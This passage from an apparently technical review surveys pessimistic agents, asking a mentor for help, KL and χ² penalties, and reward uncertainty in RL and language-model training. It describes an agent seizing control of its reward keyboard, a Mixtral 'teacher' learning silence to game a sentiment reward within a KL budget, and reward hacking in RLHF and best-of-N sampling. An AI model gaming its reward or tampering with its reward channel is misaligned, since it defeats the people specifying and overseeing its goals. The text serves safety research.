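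This is hard to reconcile with the case for the agent's usefulness. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform people, because people often miss patterns that their observations make 99% certain. An agent with a β that close to 1 could rely only on patterns that are almost beyond doubt. The theorem shows that it will eventually match its mentor, but gives no limit on how long that takes.

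The result also depends on several assumptions. The true world must be among the agent's world models. This is a mild assumption if the models include all computable worlds, but then no computer could carry out the calculation. The mentor's policy must be among the agent's models of the mentor, and observed rewards must stay above some positive minimum. A program with limited time and memory must be able to recognise E, though nobody needs to have written that program. The protection covers only the first occurrence of E, so it ends if the mentor causes E once.

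Cohen and Hutter hope pessimism would also discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the reward on a keyboard. One world model equates reward with the typed number, and another equates it with the operator's satisfaction. Both models fit the history, but taking over the keyboard earns little reward under the second, so a pessimistic agent has little reason to try it. They present this argument as informal and unsettled.

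### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models use a more practical safeguard. They train the model to earn reward but penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its behaviour and that of a base model, which imitates human text. Jiang and Xie had already called this penalty a weak way to stay within the data. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a further problem that arises because the base model only approximates the people it imitates.

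Suppose a trusted person never takes action X, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator still predicts the person very well, with a divergence of only 0.01 nats (units based on natural logarithms). An agent that always takes X has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, which a typical budget may allow, but an infinite divergence from the person, who never takes X.

New situations make this worse. A careful imitator can't rule out that the person would behave differently after something unprecedented, because it has no record of how they act in such cases. It must consider the possibility that the person acts as usual until the new event and then maximises the agent's reward by any means. The doctored copy of the world couldn't be ruled out for the same reason. Keeping such possibilities open protects Cohen and Hutter's planner, which assumes the worst, but here it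 gives a reward-seeking agent something to exploit.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty for switching to near-maximal reward is at most the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a few other quantities. The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it runs. If the description takes 50 bits, the total penalty is at most about 35 nats. More training data barely helps, because simple events without precedent keep occurring. The proof assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis, which no real language model does.

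They therefore ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a chat and earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was the base model and also wrote the student's replies. Episodes ended at 256 tokens (word fragments), and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

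With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget to establish the silence in the first few replies and needed little more to maintain it. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. Ten nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model produces it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded teachers would answer a student with repeated silence.

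GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. In longer chats with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter chats and the 20-nat agent was silent more often, although the divergence per token was lower. A small average divergence per token can therefore hide a large change in behaviour. The experiment used only seven training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. It shows that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern within a small divergence budget, but it doesn't test the theory's claim about unprecedented events.

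The proposed remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. If one model gives left 70% and right 30%, and another gives 50% each, the pessimistic imitator gives left 50% and right 30%, and asks for help with the remaining 20%. When the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person, and can never take an action that the person would never take.

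No one knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble as a possible step, but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis. The imitator must also keep asking for a long time. The theory guarantees that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. A probability that falls as t^(−0.4), where t is the number of steps so far, would satisfy this condition, but the imitator would still ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

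### How often an agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out how many questions such an agent must ask and how many mistakes it must make. In each round, the agent sees an input, then acts or asks a mentor. Each action it takes has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is its overall chance of survival. The agent never observes the chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

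The problem has no general solution. For any agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, there is a setting where the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This setting divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so learning the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks in few of the sections. It guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 0.005%, but together they reduce the chance of survival to about four in a million.

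A guarantee is possible with two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and the mentor's answer for one input must remain nearly as good for similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call the second assumption local generalisation. Their agent follows a standard learning algorithm, which sometimes asks at random, and also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each one cheap. Over T rounds, the expected shortfall from the mentor's chance of survival and the expected number of questions are at most of order

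$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T+D^n\Big)$$

where n is the number of dimensions of the input, d measures the complexity of the policy class, L is how quickly an answer loses value with distance, σ is larger when the inputs are less concentrated, and D is the largest distance between two inputs. As T grows, the total risk shrinks to zero, and so does the share of rounds with a question.

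Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a version with slightly different exponents. The table shows the powers of T in both papers for a million rounds, leaving out all other factors:

| Dimensions | Shortfall, 2024 | Questions, 2024 | Shortfall, 2025 | Questions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
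| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks in more than half the rounds, and the limit on risk has hardly changed. Reducing the 2024 factor to 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds. These are worst-case growth rates, so a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions. But the theorems give no practical assurance for inputs such as camera images unless a few numbers are enough to describe everything relevant.

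The 2025 paper also covers reward. It considers environments where one action leads to lasting high reward and another to lasting low reward, and a new agent cannot tell which is which. With a mentor and local generalisation, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the rate at which it asks for help falls to zero. The comparison starts both from the same state and lets each follow its own path, so an irreparable error counts against the agent even if it does its best afterwards.

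### When the reward itself is in doubt

In language-model training, the reward is usually the uncertain quantity. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model then trains to score well. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the resulting failure, reward hacking, as making decisions with a misspecified model. For example, the replies become repetitive or wordy and score well although people dislike them. The review's general remedy is to subtract a multiple of an uncertainty score from the predicted reward, as MOPO does with its model error.

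A single reward model outputs one number and no measure of doubt, so researchers have trained several and combined their scores. Some took the average, some the lowest, and some the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\eta\,\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\eta}\big]$$

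The expectation is over the possible rewards r for one reply, and η is the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose four reward models all give reply A a 6, while three give reply B a 9 and the fourth gives it a 1. B has the higher average, 7 to 6, but A has the higher minimum, 6 to 1. The formula gives B 6.33 at η = 10 and 2.39 at η = 1, approaching the average as η grows and the minimum as η shrinks. For large η, it is close to the average minus the disagreement penalty, which is the variance divided by 2η.

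None of these rules helps with an error that all the models share. If all four learned from the same comparisons to score longer replies higher, they may all give a long, empty reply a 9, and then every rule gives it a 9. Ensembles of dynamics models and Q-networks have the same weakness. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) adds disagreement among the people whose preferences the model learns as a second source of uncertainty. This could flag replies that people disagree about, but not a mistake that the people and the models all make.

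Pessimism can also apply after training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the results eventually get worse as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare reply that the reward model badly overrates.

Suppose 90% of replies are worth 0.5, 9.9% are worth 0.8, and the reward model scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 0.1% are worthless, but the reward model gives them a score of 1.

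| Rule | Chance of a worthless reply | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1% | 0.69 |
| Best of 30 | 3% | 0.76 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 0.29 |
| Pessimistic selection, η = 0.01 | 3% | 0.78 |

The pessimistic rule gives each reply a weight of (score − λ)/η, or zero if that is negative, with λ set so that the weights average 1 over the language model's replies. It then accepts each reply with probability proportional to its weight. Here λ is 0.702, so a reply worth 0.8 becomes about 10 times as likely as before and a worthless one about 30 times as likely. Because the factor of 30 doesn't grow with N, the worthless replies stay at 3%. The rule limits how far a high score can raise a rare reply's probability, but it doesn't detect that the worthless replies are bad.

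This amounts to maximising the score minus η times the χ² divergence from the language model, a kind of penalty that also appears in the analysis of CQL. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by C, the ratio of a reply's probability under the best policy to its probability under the language model, averaged over the best policy's replies. If ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary replies, then with the best η the loss is at most √(C·ε²), up to constants, and no method can do better in the worst case. For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is C/N + √(N·ε²), ignoring logarithms. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.19 for best-of-N at the best N and 0.03 for the pessimistic rule.

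On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the pessimistic rule's accuracy didn't fall. The rule still requires choosing η, and the best value depends on C and ε, which may be unknown. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each reply's score before picking the best, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. The approach depends on the estimate being high for unusual replies and low for ordinary ones.

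*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the χ² penalty during training, in a method that learns directly from people's comparisons. Huang and colleagues report that it reaches the best possible growth rate, while a KL penalty can fail to, whatever its strength. As with CQL, the χ² penalty is much stricter about rare behaviour. For something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations, the χ² penalty is about 11,000 as Huang and colleagues define it, compared with 10 for KL. A χ² limit might therefore have prevented the silent teacher, but Cohen and colleagues tested only the KL limit. Huang and colleagues also find that good coverage of one policy isn't enough for a guarantee if people's preferences don't reduce to a single score for each reply.

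### Where the comparison with offline learning can fail

Offline experiments show that pessimism affects which options an agent chooses in a simulator. They leave out several problems that an agent faces when it must stay within known bounds in the real world.

The known region may itself be dangerous. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests a simulated robot that must pass an expanding trap to reach its goal. One safety filter tracked the robot's estimated values and how often it had visited each place. When the robot drifted into low-value states, the filter steered it back towards the goal, which took it into the centre of the trap. Another safeguard, which models whether the robot can undo its moves, cut the share of runs lost to the trap from 63% to zero in one setting and from 85% to 21% in a harder one.

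The best defence of pessimism is that it can make an agent about as safe as its mentor or its data, and people can choose both. They can delete known hazards from a log, as Li and colleagues did with partial success. Cohen and Hutter's agent also judges whole histories, so it can treat a familiar action in a changed world, or a new combination of familiar steps, as unprecedented. But if the mentor regularly does something harmful that the reward doesn't penalise, pessimism gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

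A second gap is that stopping may not be safe. MOReL's halt state ends an imagined rollout, but a real robot that stops on a ramp may roll backwards, so a real agent needs a fallback that works where it stops. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a mentor, who takes over before the doubtful action. The agent in *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) learns to recognise and avoid states it can't get out of alone, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, and asks for help if it enters one anyway. Asking afterwards works for a dropped object, which a person can pick up, but help would come too late after a fatal dose of a drug.

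Everything so far relies on the agent recognizing when it is in doubt, but a detector can be wrong with high confidence. Plaut and colleagues discuss two X-rays, one showing a 3-millimetre spot and the other a 3.1-millimetre spot. If the risk of cancer jumps just above 3 millimetres, a detector that compares sizes will classify the second X-ray as familiar, and the agent won't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place the two far apart. The agent only needs to measure distances in that encoding, not construct it. But the distance measure must still reflect the danger, which their guarantee assumes. Cohen and Hutter avoid the problem by considering every computable world, but nobody can run the calculation this requires. I know of no reply that is both sound and practical, so this is the most serious objection to relying on pessimism alone.

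Inaction can also do harm, as when a surgical robot freezes halfway through an operation. In the formal models, waiting is an action like any other, with its own value or its own chance of catastrophe, so a pessimistic agent has no built-in preference for it. Cohen and colleagues also suggest giving unfinished tasks a utility of zero, which encourages the agent to act whenever its limits allow. These solutions depend on a mentor who responds at once. In the models of Cohen and Hutter and of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor responds within the same step, but a driver who has stopped watching the road may need several seconds to take over a car. A system with slower mentors has to ask for help earlier, while waiting is still safe, or have a tested emergency routine.

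An agent can also be so cautious that nobody wants to use it. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good. Asking for help too often is also a problem. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) considers a robot exploring difficult terrain under a remote operator, and notes that constant or badly timed interventions add to the operator's workload without improving the robot's performance. Its method uses conservative Q-learning to learn from recorded data when a request is likely to help. Pessimism then applies to the decision to ask, and the system has the usual problem of situations that the recordings don't cover.

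The argument for accepting some lost performance depends on how bad the alternative could be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's goals with one that understands the environment but optimises the wrong goal. The second agent can do substantially worse because it uses its knowledge to pursue something nobody wanted. An agent that only matches its mentor may be preferable where that danger is real, but the same caution mostly wastes the mentor's time when mistakes are minor and reversible.
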